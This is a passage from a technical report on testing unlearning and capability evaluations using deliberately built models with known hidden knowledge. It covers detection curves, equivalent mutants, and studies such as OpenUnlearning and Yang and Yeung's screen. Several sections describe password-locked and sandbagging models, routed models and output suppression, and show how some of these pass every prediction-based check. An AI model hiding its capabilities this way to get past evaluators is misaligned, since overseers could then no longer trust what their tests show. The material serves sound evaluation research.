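Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result can change the odds that a model is bad in safety testing generally. The change depends on how much more often the procedure flags bad models than good ones. If it flags 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones, a clean result divides the odds that the model is bad by nine. If it flags 90% of bad models and 85% of good ones, a clean result divides those odds by only 1.5, and even five independent clean results reduce them less than one from the first procedure. If it flags 90% of both, a clean result doesn't change the odds, even though the procedure catches the same share of bad models in all three cases.

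Repeating a mediocre evaluation adds nothing if it misses the same models every time, as it would with the password-locked models. Two passes at 75% sensitivity would reduce the 22% to 7% only if they were independent. A different kind of evaluation is more likely to help than a repeat, provided that the evaluator uses the mutants to check whether it catches those the first one missed.

### Detection curves

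Sensitivity also depends on how much of the capability a mutant retains. Crack inspectors plot the probability of detection against crack size, and unlearning evaluators can plot it against the amount of capability retained.

We can calculate the curve exactly for a simple evaluation. In the example of Kaleem's invented people, there are 48 birthplaces to forget and 12 possible cities. The evaluation reports a remaining capability if a model answers more than 15% of the questions correctly, which means at least eight. We assume that a partial-removal model always gets its retained facts right and guesses the others.

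| Facts kept, out of 48 | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 6 | 88% |
| 7 | 97% |
| 8 or more | 100% |

The first row is the false-alarm rate. The evaluation reliably detects a model that keeps seven facts, but about two-thirds of the time it misses one that keeps three. A pass therefore supports a claim like "the model probably retains fewer than seven openly accessible facts", which is more useful than "the model has forgotten".

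Inspectors summarise such a curve by $a_{90}$, the size at which they detect 90% of cracks. Here $a_{90}$ is seven facts, the smallest whole number at which the probability of detection reaches 90%. Because inspectors estimate the curve from a sample, they usually quote $a_{90/95}$, which Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* defines as the size at which there is 95% confidence that the probability of detection is 90%. According to AFGROW, no practical flaw size is certain to be detected.

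Most evaluations are too complicated for the builder to calculate the curve, so the builder has to estimate it from mutants of different strengths. The AFGROW handbook recommends at least 60 cracks of evenly spread sizes for hit-or-miss results. Very large and very small cracks are of little use, it explains, because inspectors nearly always find the large ones and miss the small ones. In the example, models that keep 12 facts would always exceed the limit, so testing them would reveal almost nothing about where the curve rises. Six models at each level from one to ten facts would be a much better use of 60 mutants. If the evaluator records each model's score instead of just the verdict, the handbook's minimum falls to 30, because the scores also show how close each model came to the limit.

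A curve is valid only for the kind of mutant that produced it. If a password-locked model guesses when it isn't given its password, this quiz would flag it 4% of the time, whether it kept one fact or all 48. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) applies the same caution to a negative result about trained networks. The researchers added a known signal to their data at increasing strengths to find out what the test could have detected. Detection became reliable only when the signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one they had measured in the real data, and they note that this threshold holds only for the type of signal they injected.

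A forum post on calibrating alignment evaluations proposes training models to show a fault such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) at rates from 5% to 50%, then plotting how often an evaluation detects it. The area under this detection curve would measure the evaluation's power, and the point where the curve meets the horizontal axis would be the smallest detectable fault.

The curves are a good idea, but both summaries have problems. If an evaluation has any false alarms, its curve starts above zero, at 4% in the example, and may never meet the axis. The area depends on the range of strengths the builder chose. (It is not the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which measures how well a metric ranks models that have the knowledge above models that lack it.) The 90% point avoids the first problem and depends much less on the chosen range.

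### Tuning to the mutants

When an evaluation misses a mutant, the natural response is to improve the evaluation until it detects that mutant, as programmers do in mutation testing. The score on those mutants is then no longer a fair estimate of sensitivity, because the developer has fitted the evaluation to them.

Chance alone can make a mutation score much too high. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an evaluation on 20 mutants and keeps the one that scores best. If every version has a true sensitivity of 75% and their misses are independent, the best score will be about 91% on average. Real versions would share many of their misses, which would reduce this error but not eliminate it.

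An evaluation can also become good at detecting the method used to build the mutants, for instance from the implausibly low probabilities in Kaleem's suppressed models. Testing it on copies built with new random seeds wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would have the same flaw.

Sheshadri and colleagues took a step toward preventing this by setting aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools, so that they could adjust the tools without running the full investigation each time. But their reported results include those 12 models. One of their two showcase examples, in which a tool for reading activations raised the investigator's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, uses one of them. All 12 also had the weaker of the two kinds of training against confessing. On average, tools that use the model's internals helped on some models with the weaker training and made results worse on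 models with the stronger kind. The stronger training probably made the behaviours harder to find, but tuning the tools on models with the weaker training may explain part of the difference.

Sealed mutants are a stricter remedy. Someone other than the evaluation's developers builds a second set of mutants and clean controls, using some operators and base models that the developers have never seen. This builder keeps the models and the recipes secret. The developers finish the evaluation, including its threshold and elicitation budget, and hand it over. The builder then runs it once on the sealed models in random order and publishes every verdict, along with the evidence that each mutant has the capability.

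The sealed set has to be large enough to support the intended claim. A claim of 95% sensitivity requires 59 independent mutants, even if the evaluation catches every one. The set can also be used only once. After the developers learn which models the evaluation missed and revise it, those models become ordinary development mutants, and the next score needs a new sealed set.

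## Equivalent mutants: when there is nothing to detect

The mutation score leaves out equivalent mutants, so somebody has to decide which mutants those are. Take a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

Suppose a mutation operator changes `>` to `>=` in a function that compares `a` and `b` and returns one of them. The two versions take different branches only when `a` and `b` are equal, and then they return the same value, so no test can tell them apart. Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, found a Java version of this example among mutants that students had written by hand. A similar change to the car-rental function altered its behaviour, because a 21-year-old could no longer rent a car. The tester therefore can't recognise an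 equivalent mutant from the operator alone.

*Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) lists three conditions for killing a mutant. A test has to run the changed code, the change has to alter the program's internal state, and the altered state has to affect an output that the test can observe. Among 215 equivalent mutants from real Java projects, 2% were in code that never runs, 67% left the internal state unchanged, and 31% altered the state without affecting any output. In a typical case, the mutant sets a variable to 1 instead of 0, but the program overwrites the variable before reading it, so no test could observe the difference.

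No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. To see why, take any program `P` and write this function:

```
def original():
    run(P)
    return 0
```

A function runs a program `P` and then returns 0, and its mutant returns 1 instead. If `P` eventually stops, the two versions return different numbers. If `P` runs forever, neither version returns anything, so they are equivalent. An algorithm that could always determine whether two versions are equivalent could therefore determine whether any program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

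Many individual cases are still easy to decide. A single input on which the two programs return different values proves that they are not equivalent, but even a million passed tests don't prove equivalence, because the mutant might fail the next one.

Estimated rates of equivalent mutants vary with the operators and the programs. Kushigian and colleagues spent over 160 hours checking 1,992 mutants by hand and estimated rates between 1.8% and 5.2% in seven projects, with a median of 3.0%. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%. *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) reports about 40% for an aircraft collision-avoidance program. Even a low rate is a nuisance, because tests kill only non-equivalent mutants and so leave a higher proportion of equivalent ones among the survivors. If 5%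 of mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80% of all mutants, a quarter of the survivors are equivalent.

### How well people and tools recognise them

Straubinger and colleagues studied five years of data from Code Defenders, a game that students at the University of Passau played in a software testing course. Some players wrote mutants of a Java class and others wrote tests to kill them. The data contain 18,223 mutants of ten classes, and tests killed 91% of them. The researchers used compiler checks and a hand-checked sample of the rest to estimate that 5.75% of all the mutants were equivalent.

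A player who suspected that a mutant was equivalent could challenge its author. The author then had to write a test that killed the mutant or concede that it was equivalent and lose its points. Authors conceded 1,000 times, and 658 of those mutants were not equivalent.

Some of them may have conceded only to get on with the game, since a challenge stopped them from submitting new mutants. One class accounted for 379 of the 658 errors, and in the other nine, authors were right in 287 of 566 concessions, or about half. In an older experiment with Cobol programs, which Straubinger and colleagues cite, competent programmers classified 80% of mutants correctly. People are probably better at this than the overall figure suggests, but one person's opinion is still a poor reason to drop a mutant from the score.

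Some researchers avoid judging each mutant individually. *Cerebro* treats every mutant that survived both the developers' tests and automatically generated ones as equivalent. These survivors make up 19% of the mutants in its Java programs, several times the median rate of equivalent mutants that Kushigian and colleagues estimated. Different programs and operators may explain part of the gap, but many of the survivors are probably just hard to kill. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*. They run mutants against test suites with 35 or 80 times as many tests as the standard ones and label survivors "undetected" instead of "equivalent".

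Compilers can identify some equivalent mutants. In 2015, Papadakis, Jia and colleagues proposed Trivial Compiler Equivalence, a check that compiles the original and the mutant and compares the results. Programs with identical compiled code must behave identically, so the check gives almost no false positives, but it misses many equivalent mutants. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* reports a success rate of 30%. On the students' mutants, the check found 16.7%, or 41.5% with an extra optimisation step. On the mutants that Kushigian and colleagues checked, two versions of the check found only 3.3% and 5.1%. Ten simple rules that Kushigian and colleagues wrote themselves found 29%, although they had written the rules after studying those same mutants.

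Language models can find more equivalent mutants, but their scores need careful interpretation. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B as a judge and checked it against 381 mutants that people had classified. Of the mutants it called equivalent, 79% were (a precision of 0.79), but it found only 47% of all the equivalent ones (a recall of 0.47). When a simple program first stripped out added comments and discarded mutants identical to the original, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. Foster and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mutants being easy, since many differed from the original only by a comment describing a nonexistent bug.

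Shu and colleagues got their best results from small code models that they fine-tuned for the task. These reached F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 86.6% for Java and 91.6% for C. But the training and test mutants came from the same few programs, so an unfamiliar program could be harder.

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5, on 200 pairs of equivalent programs. The models gave the right verdict in 906 of 1,000 cases, but a model that always answered "equivalent" would have been right in all of them. The proofs are more informative than the verdicts. When the models had to write proofs that software could check, the checker accepted 56.4% at the first attempt and 79.7% after giving feedback. For the two strongest models, the figure with feedback was above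 97%. A proof that passes an independent check is good evidence even if the model that wrote it is unreliable, so checked proofs are the most promising of these methods for ordinary programs.

### Three cases in language models

None of these tools carries over directly, because even two clean controls differ in their weights and answers. A builder instead needs to know whether the supposed mutant has more of the target capability than clean controls do. Three things might make the builder doubt that it does.

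First, the planting may have failed. The learning rate may have been too low for the model to learn the facts, or training it to hide them may have erased them. A model with none of the target capability is an equivalent mutant. But if a model kept only 3 of the 12 facts it should have kept, it is a weaker mutant than planned, and the builder should relabel it and keep it in the count.

Second, the model may have learned the target facts, but a clean control may be able to infer the same answers from the retained text. Suppose the target is a novelist's nationality, and the retained text says that she grew up in Lisbon and writes in Portuguese. The mutant and the control both answer "Portuguese", so the excess $\rho_e(M)$ is zero and the mutant is equivalent with respect to that fact. If the target also includes her date of birth, which the control can't infer, there is a difference to detect,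 and an evaluation limited to nationality misses it. The builder therefore has to judge equivalence against everything the removal was supposed to cover, not only the questions the evaluator asked.

The hardest case is a capability that exists but lies beyond the stated elicitation budget. Software testing has a precedent in equivalent mutants, which Kushigian and colleagues define as mutants that no test can distinguish from the original program through its public interface. They exclude tests that measure running time or inspect the program's internals, so a mutant that returns the right value ten times more slowly is equivalent, even though a timing test would detect it.

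A removal evaluation needs a similar boundary, which should come from the claim the evaluation has to support. A routed model whose switch withstands every prompt is an equivalent mutant if the claim covers only people who send prompts, but not if it covers people who download the weights, because they can remove the switch.

A password-locked model is not equivalent under either claim, because a single prompt containing the password reveals the capability, and one query is within the budget. The model is still hard to detect because the evaluator doesn't know the password. Straubinger and colleagues give a similar example from software. A student changed a check that a string *starts with* a double hyphen into a check that it *contains* one. Only an unusual input, with a double hyphen in the middle, reveals the difference. Such an input exists, so the mutant is not equivalent, even if nobody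 has thought to try it.

If the claim is only about what an outsider could find with, say, 10,000 queries, it is fair to object that attackers won't know the password either, since a long random password would put the capability out of their reach. But the evaluator has to state that narrower claim before seeing the results. Otherwise, any miss could be excused afterwards as beyond the query budget.

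### How the choice changes the score

Suppose a builder makes 40 supposed mutants and an evaluation detects 24. Of the 16 it misses, planting failed in four, and the controls can infer the answers in three. Another five are routed models that no prompt can unlock, and the last four are just hard to detect.

| Left out as equivalent | Detected | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 40 | 60% |
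| The 4 failed plantings | 24 | 36 | 67% |
| Also the 3 with inferable answers | 24 | 33 | 73% |
| Also the 5 routed models | 24 | 28 | 86% |
| All 16 misses | 24 | 24 | 100% |

The right score is 73% for openly released weights and 86% for a model that the public can only prompt. An evaluator can honestly report either figure if the claim is published next to it. The last row is wrong under both claims, because the four remaining models have a capability that somebody could bring out within the budget. An evaluator would get that row's score by following the shortcut in *Cerebro* and assuming that every survivor is equivalent.

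Leaving out a mutant that the evaluation really missed is worse than counting an equivalent one, because it makes the evaluation look better than it is, and somebody may trust a pass they should have doubted. When the evidence is unclear, keeping the mutant in is safer.

Software testers need to check only the surviving mutants for equivalence, because no test can kill an equivalent program. A removal evaluation, however, can flag a model that has nothing to detect, either by chance or because the builder's training damaged it. If the builder checks only the missed mutants, these false alarms still count as detections. Suppose two of the 24 detected models were also failed plantings. The score for open weights would then be 22 out of 31, or 71%, instead of 73%. The builder should therefore check every mutant before anyone runs the evaluation.

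### Certification by a key

The check is easy for locked and routed models because the builder holds a key (the password or control of the switch) and can test the same model with and without it. If the model does better with the key, and the key doesn't help answer the questions, then the model had an ability it wasn't displaying.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made this an explicit rule in a game at the UK AI Security Institute, where one team built models that hid their abilities and another tried to identify them. A hidden-ability model qualified only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The gain had to be replicable and statistically significant ($p < 0.05$ in McNemar's test on 100 samples), and the password could not contain any information about how to solve the task. One model's password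 was a formatting detail. The model performed well when the description of its tools used two-space indentation and badly when it used the usual four spaces.

McNemar's test is for paired results, such as the same 100 questions with and without a password. It ignores every question on which the model is right both times or wrong both times. Let $g$ be the number of questions the model gets right only with the password, and $\ell$ the number it gets right only without it. If the password made no difference, each of these $n = g + \ell$ changes would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. In the exact form of the test, when gains outnumber losses,

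$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\ell}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

Here are two made-up models that both improve from 40 right answers to 50:

| | Gained | Lost | Net gain | $p$ | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 14 | 4 | 10 points | 0.03 | Yes |
| Model 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 points | 0.10 | No |

For Model 1, 18 answers changed. The chance of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 4,048 in 262,144, or about 1.5%, and doubling it gives 3.1%. For Model 2, the chance of ten or fewer heads in 30 tosses is about 4.9%, which doubles to 9.9%. Model 2's answers changed more often in both directions, so its net gain of ten could more easily be luck. With a gain of exactly ten points, a model passes only if it loses five or fewer questions.

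Failing the rule doesn't show that Model 2 is an equivalent mutant. The best estimate is still that the password helps by ten points, but the test was too small to confirm it. If the builder asked 200 questions and the pattern held, with 40 gained and 20 lost, $p$ would fall to about 0.01. The builder should choose the larger sample in advance, because adding questions until the result becomes significant would eventually let almost any model pass.

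A builder of removal mutants who uses this rule should also give the clean controls the password and require the unlocked mutant to beat them by a clear margin. A gain with the password shows that the model was underperforming without it, but not that the model has a residual capability. Suppose a builder trains a model to choose wrong answers on a four-option test unless it sees the password. Without the password it scores 15%, and with the password it guesses and scores 25%. The model gains ten points but may know nothing about the subject.

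Ten points is also a small gain to require of a model that is supposed to have kept everything. The locked models in the 39-model suite should go from about four right answers out of 48 to nearly all 48. A model that gained only five or six might pass a rule like this one, even though most of the planted facts were missing or still locked. The builder should record how much the key recovers, since that sets a lower limit on the mutant's strength.

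### When the key does not work

If the password restores the capability, that proves the model still has it, but a password that fails doesn't prove the capability is gone. Later training could have taught the model to ignore the password, for instance, or a formatting error could have changed how the model reads it. In either case the facts might still be in the weights.

Taylor and colleagues ran into this problem with their benign models, which were supposed to hide nothing. They did not allow these models to lose more than five points on any task in the game, because they could not reliably verify that a model had lost an ability rather than hidden it. Two of these models lost about ten points on a set of hacking challenges during fine-tuning. The team left those challenges out of the game for both models because it could not easily rule out a hidden ability, even though it had trained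 the models itself and had never tried to hide anything in them.

Training records can sometimes prove that a model lacks the target knowledge, which a failed key cannot. If a bug kept the target facts out of the training data, and the facts are invented and impossible to infer, the model never learned them and the builder can safely call it equivalent. If the model did see the facts and the key fails, the builder can try other ways to elicit them, such as training the model on some of the facts and testing it on unrelated ones. These methods should differ from the evaluation being tested.

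When every attempt to find the capability in a mutant fails, "unresolved" is a better label than "equivalent", and the evaluator can report the score with and without the unresolved mutants. In the example with 40 models, suppose the builder cannot prove that the four models with failed plantings lack the capability. For open weights, the score is 24 out of 33 if none of the four has the capability and 24 out of 37 if they all do. The evaluator should then report a range of 65% to 73%, along with the number of unresolved mutants.

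## Two studies that tested unlearning evaluations on models of known status

Two studies come closest to the procedure described above. *OpenUnlearning* measures how well common metrics separate models that saw the target facts from models that did not. Yang and Yeung tested a pass-or-fail screen on models in which they had deliberately hidden the facts.

### Sixty models that hide nothing

*OpenUnlearning* uses the 60 copies of Llama-3.2-1B described earlier, 30 with the target knowledge and 30 without it. The copies differ in training text, learning rate and length of training. The target knowledge is 400 questions and answers about 20 of TOFU's fictional authors. The researchers scored every model with 12 metrics, rescaled so that a score near 1 is strong evidence of the knowledge. They also reworded the test questions, because TOFU tests models on the same questions used in training,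 which can inflate the scores.

Extraction Strength measures how little of an answer a model needs to be given to complete the rest. A model that needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.7. Exact Memorization is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true tokens before each one. Truth Ratio is the probability of a correct paraphrase divided by the combined probability of that paraphrase and a wrong answer, so it rises with knowledge, unlike TOFU's original version. The other metrics are the answer's probability, ROUGE, a paraphrased version of each, ROUGE after the prompt "Sure, here is the answer:", and four kinds of membership inference.

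The study calls a metric faithful if it separates the two groups, and measures this by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Pick one knowing and one unknowing model at random. The AUC is the probability that the metric gives the knowing model the higher score, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{u \in N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[m(p) > m(u)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[m(p) = m(u)]\Big)$$

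Here $P$ is the set of knowing models, $N$ the set of unknowing ones, and $m$ the metric. Suppose three knowing models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three unknowing ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The knowing model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the metric's AUC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

An AUC differs from a mutation score because it doesn't require a verdict on each model. In this example, the AUC is 0.89 regardless of the threshold chosen for verdicts. A threshold of 0.55 would detect two of the three models that have the knowledge, with no false alarms, and 0.35 would detect all three, with one false alarm.

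### Scores before and after an intervention

The researchers also wanted to know whether a metric's good news about an unlearned model would last. They took about 400 models made with eight unlearning methods and changed them in two ways. They stored some at 4-bit precision, and they trained some for one pass on the forget set. If $m$ is a metric's score before the change and $m'$ its score afterwards, the two measures of robustness are

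$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\ 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{m'_{\text{ret}} - m_{\text{ret}}}{m'_{\text{unl}} - m_{\text{unl}}},\ 1\right)$$

where "unl" marks the unlearned model and "ret" the retrained reference. (The original paper labels before and after the other way round, which would reward a metric whose score jumps after quantization. Lee and colleagues, who devised the activation-patching score, restate the formula in the form above.)

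If quantization raises an unlearned model's score from 0.2 to 0.4, $Q$ is 0.5. Rounding the weights cannot have added the target facts, so the first score was probably too low. If training on the forget set raises the reference's score by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, $R$ is also 0.5. The unlearned model regained the facts faster than the reference, the clean control, learned them for the first time.

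The overall score combines faithfulness with both kinds of robustness through harmonic means, which stay low if any part is low.

| Metric | Faithfulness (AUC) | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
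| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

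Truth Ratio orders about 855 of the 900 possible pairs correctly, and ROUGE about 711. ROUGE probably does worse because a model can match much of an answer's standard phrasing without having learned the fact in it. Three of the four membership-inference metrics separate the groups about as well as any other metric, but their scores on unlearned models often rise after quantization. Extraction Strength comes first overall because it does fairly well on everything, though it leads only on quantization.

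The ranking near the top of the table is less certain than it looks. With 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04 if the models are independent, and the error could be larger here because they share one base model. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test on 60 models of the same design, Truth Ratio again scored 0.95, but Exact Memorization fell from 0.90 to 0.82 and ROUGE from 0.79 to 0.72.

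The robustness columns have a different weakness, which is that they don't come from models of known status. Nobody knows how much the 400 unlearned models retain. The researchers also excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and models that the metric still flagged as knowing the facts. The second filter depends on the metric, so each row covers a different set of models.

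### Open retention only

None of the 30 knowing models was trained to conceal what it knew. They are like the K models in the 39-model suite, except that some were trained on the facts only as biographies or paraphrases and so resemble the one-format mutants. A metric that separates them from the unknowing models can detect knowledge that is openly accessible or in an unfamiliar format. This result gives little evidence about whether the metric can detect knowledge hidden behind a password, a switch or a layer of suppression.

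The jailbreak metric scored 0.83 for faithfulness, slightly above ordinary ROUGE at 0.79. Its prompt is meant to overcome refusals, but these models did not refuse, so the experiment could not have shown how useful the prompt is. The researchers expect that the field will need adversarial models to challenge better metrics.

*OpenUnlearning* also labels each model by what was in its training data, not by a test of what it learned. A model trained on the biographies for five passes at the lowest learning rate may have learned very few facts. It would then be a weak mutant, or even an equivalent one, and a metric that correctly gave it a low score would still lose AUC. Some of the shortfall from a perfect AUC may therefore be due to the models rather than the metrics.

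### Who has used the test bed since

Lee and colleagues made the clearest later use of the 60-model design, testing 20 metrics on it and on 150 unlearned models. Their own Unlearning Depth Score separated the 60 models well and scored 0.93 for robustness and 0.95 overall. It has an advantage over most of the other metrics because it uses a retrained model as a reference, but a reference alone is not enough, since CKA also uses one and separated the models poorly.

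They also changed the robustness formulas. In the original version, a metric that falls after quantization gets a perfect $Q$, even if it fell only because the model now writes worse sentences. Their version penalises movement in either direction. It uses a measure of agreement between two numbers, which is 1 when they are equal and falls as they move apart:

$$s(a, b) = 1 - \frac{|a - b|}{|a| + |b|}$$

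For quantization, $a$ and $b$ are the metric's scores before and after the change. For relearning, they are the changes in the scores of the unlearned model and the reference. With these formulas and a separate pool of unlearned models, Truth Ratio's combined robustness was 0.38, compared with 0.59 in the original study, and its overall score was 0.54. Extraction Strength remained the best metric that uses only outputs, at 0.88.

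*Open-MMUnlearning* rebuilt the test for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, using six training sets and five learning rates. The ranking was very different. BLEU, a measure of word overlap similar to ROUGE, was best overall at 0.95, and ROUGE was second at 0.92. Truth Ratio's faithfulness fell to 0.81, while its robustness to relearning rose to 0.99. The study tested 13 metrics, not including Extraction Strength, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison with the retrained reference was the most faithful at 0.99.

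Some of these differences may arise because the models trained on the target people learned little about them. In the same paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the model trained on all the data filled in 13.5% of the blanks about the targets correctly, and the model trained without data about them filled in 12.5%. On a second set of questions about the targets, the first model got 27% of the multiple-choice items right and the second got 40%. However, the first model gave the right answers a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the second. Fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice accuracy were among the least faithful metrics, with AUCs near 0.6, but no metric based on correct answers could distinguish the models well if they answer about equally badly.

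*Measure, Don't Optimize* audited all 398 unlearned models that *OpenUnlearning* released for TOFU, then retrained a selection of them. The models are a convenient shared collection, but they can't be used to measure how often an evaluation is wrong because their status is unknown.

### Four invented facts and a matched reference

Yang and Yeung built a much smaller task and repeated it across many more base models. They used nine models from five families, with roughly 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each with five random seeds, giving 45 combinations that they call cells. In each cell, a model learned four target facts and four facts to keep, all about made-up words. To make the retrained reference, they used the same stream of training text with the four targets left out. They then applied five kinds of unlearning method, at several settings each, to produce 820 candidate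 models.

They measured losses in nats (natural-log units), so a loss that is one nat lower means a probability $e \approx 2.72$ times as high.

Their screen looks for targets that a candidate still predicts suspiciously well. For each target fact, it takes the candidate's loss on wordings that no training used and subtracts the loss of the base model, which never learned the fact:

$$\Delta_i = \text{loss}_{\text{candidate}}(i) - \text{loss}_{\text{base}}(i)$$

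It does the same for probes, which are invented facts of the same type that no model ever learned. If unlearning has damaged the candidate generally, its losses should rise on both targets and probes. If the candidate still retains the targets, their $\Delta$ values should be lower than those of the probes. A one-sided rank test determines whether they are low enough to reject the candidate.

The new wordings matter because a common test of unlearning measures how closely a candidate's predictions match the reference's on the wordings used in training. Candidates that looked adequate on that test had losses on reworded targets 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, which makes the right answers about 17 times as probable. The screen excluded 77% to 87% of the candidates from methods that train directly on a forgetting loss. Those methods had mostly suppressed the particular phrasings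 they trained on.

### A sealed panel

To test the screen, Yang and Yeung held out six question templates and used them only once, on models whose status they knew. The models included the knowing model, the reference, and the routed and output-suppressed models described in the catalogue of operators. The last two were built from the knowing model with its weights intact.

| Model | Knows the targets? | Result in 45 cells |
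|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Yes | Screen rejected 45 |
| Routed | Yes, behind a switch | Screen rejected 35 |
| Output suppressed | Yes | Screen rejected 17; all prediction-based checks together rejected 33 |
| Retrained reference | No | Screen accepted 44 |

It is surprising that the rank test detected the 35 routed models, because a router answers every target question with a model that has never seen the fact. The test picked up a mismatch between targets and probes. The router sent target questions to the base model, so their $\Delta$ values were exactly zero, but it sent probe questions to the knowing model, whose losses had drifted during training.

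So the screen detected how Yang and Yeung had built the router, not the knowledge behind it. A router that sent target questions to the retrained reference would probably leave a much smaller mismatch, because the reference has drifted in a similar way. The R models in the 39-model suite work this way, so they should be harder to detect.

Output suppression, an attack that subtracts 10 from the score of each answer token, exposes a more basic limit. The attack makes the targets very hard to predict, but the screen looks only for targets that are too easy to predict, so 28 of the 45 suppressed models passed it. A further check requires a candidate's losses on the targets to be close to the reference's. It caught most of those 28 because the subtraction had raised their losses too far. In 12 cells, the subtraction happened to bring the losses close to the reference's, and the model passed every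 check based on its predictions.

Yang and Yeung used the same subtraction on every model. Someone who adjusted it to each model could presumably pass the checks far more often than 12 times in 45. Yang and Yeung point out that relearning would reveal the suppression, since the suppressed model still has the facts and recovers them immediately, and they limit their claims to models that ordinary unlearning methods produce. The 44 accepted references are also evidence only about the screen, because the closeness check compares a candidate with the reference, and the reference would pass that automatically.

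### Thresholds that the reference failed

The original plan was stricter than the screen. To be certified, a candidate also needed a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts it was supposed to keep, and it had to pass a round-trip test. In this test, Yang and Yeung retaught the candidate the target facts, then compared its predictions on the kept facts and on ordinary text with those of the knowing model. A model with no lasting damage should end up close to the original knowing model, so the remaining difference could be at most 0.5 nats.

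Yang and Yeung ran the same tests on the 820 candidates, the reference model, and the model known to have the capability. Only 3 of the candidates earned the certificate, which on its own seems to reflect badly on the unlearning methods.

| Requirement | Reference passed | Knowing model passed |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 43 of 45 | (should fail) |
| Loss on kept facts at most 0.5 | 11 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
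| Round trip at most 0.5 | 7 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| All three | 1 of 45 | (should fail) |

The knowing model had learned the kept facts and had never been through unlearning, yet its median loss on them was 1.20 nats. A short training run on four invented facts didn't produce losses as low as 0.5 nats. The round trip had a similar fault. Teaching the knowing model facts it already knew changed it by a median of 0.92 nats, because any further training changes a model a little. With 15 steps of retraining, three of the five families returned to within 0.5 nats of where they started. The change grew with longer retraining, and for the OLMo-2 model it stayed above 1.4 nats at every length.

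In this report's terms, the certificate had a specificity of 1 in 45, or about 2%. Without the clean controls, the results would have suggested that almost no unlearning method works. Yang and Yeung had written down beforehand what each possible outcome of this check would mean, and they withdrew the fixed thresholds.

Their replacement compares each candidate with the reference and allows for the noise of retraining. They measured that noise as the 90th-percentile gap, described earlier, between the three retrained copies in each family. The median across families was 0.93 nats. A candidate whose losses differ from the reference's by less than its family's gap may be no further from the reference than another retrained copy would be.

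Under the new rule, 38 candidates in 15 of the 45 cells received a certificate, but this improvement depends heavily on the tolerance. The Qwen family had the noisiest retraining, at 2.92 nats, so it got the loosest tolerance and supplied 29 of the 38. When Yang and Yeung applied the tightest family's tolerance of 0.82 nats to every model, only four candidates passed. Allowing a wider tolerance where retraining varies more is fair to the candidates, but it also makes leftover knowledge easiest to miss in those families. Three retrainings are also very few for estimating a 90th percentile.

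### Why four probes could reject nothing

An early version of the screen used four probes and excluded none of the 820 candidates. With 16 probes, the screen excluded 498.

Suppose there are $m$ targets and $n$ probes, and we rank all of them by $\Delta$. If a model treats targets and probes alike, the targets are equally likely to occupy any $m$ of the $m+n$ places in the ranking. There are $\binom{m+n}{m}$ such sets of places. The strongest evidence of leftover knowledge is that the targets fill the $m$ lowest places, and the probability of that by chance is

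$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

No p-value can be smaller, however well the model remembers the targets.

Testing many candidates at once makes a low p-value by chance more likely, so Yang and Yeung used Holm's correction. With $K$ candidates in a cell and an overall error rate of $\alpha$, the correction rejects nothing unless the smallest p-value is at most $\alpha/K$. The screen can therefore reject a candidate only if

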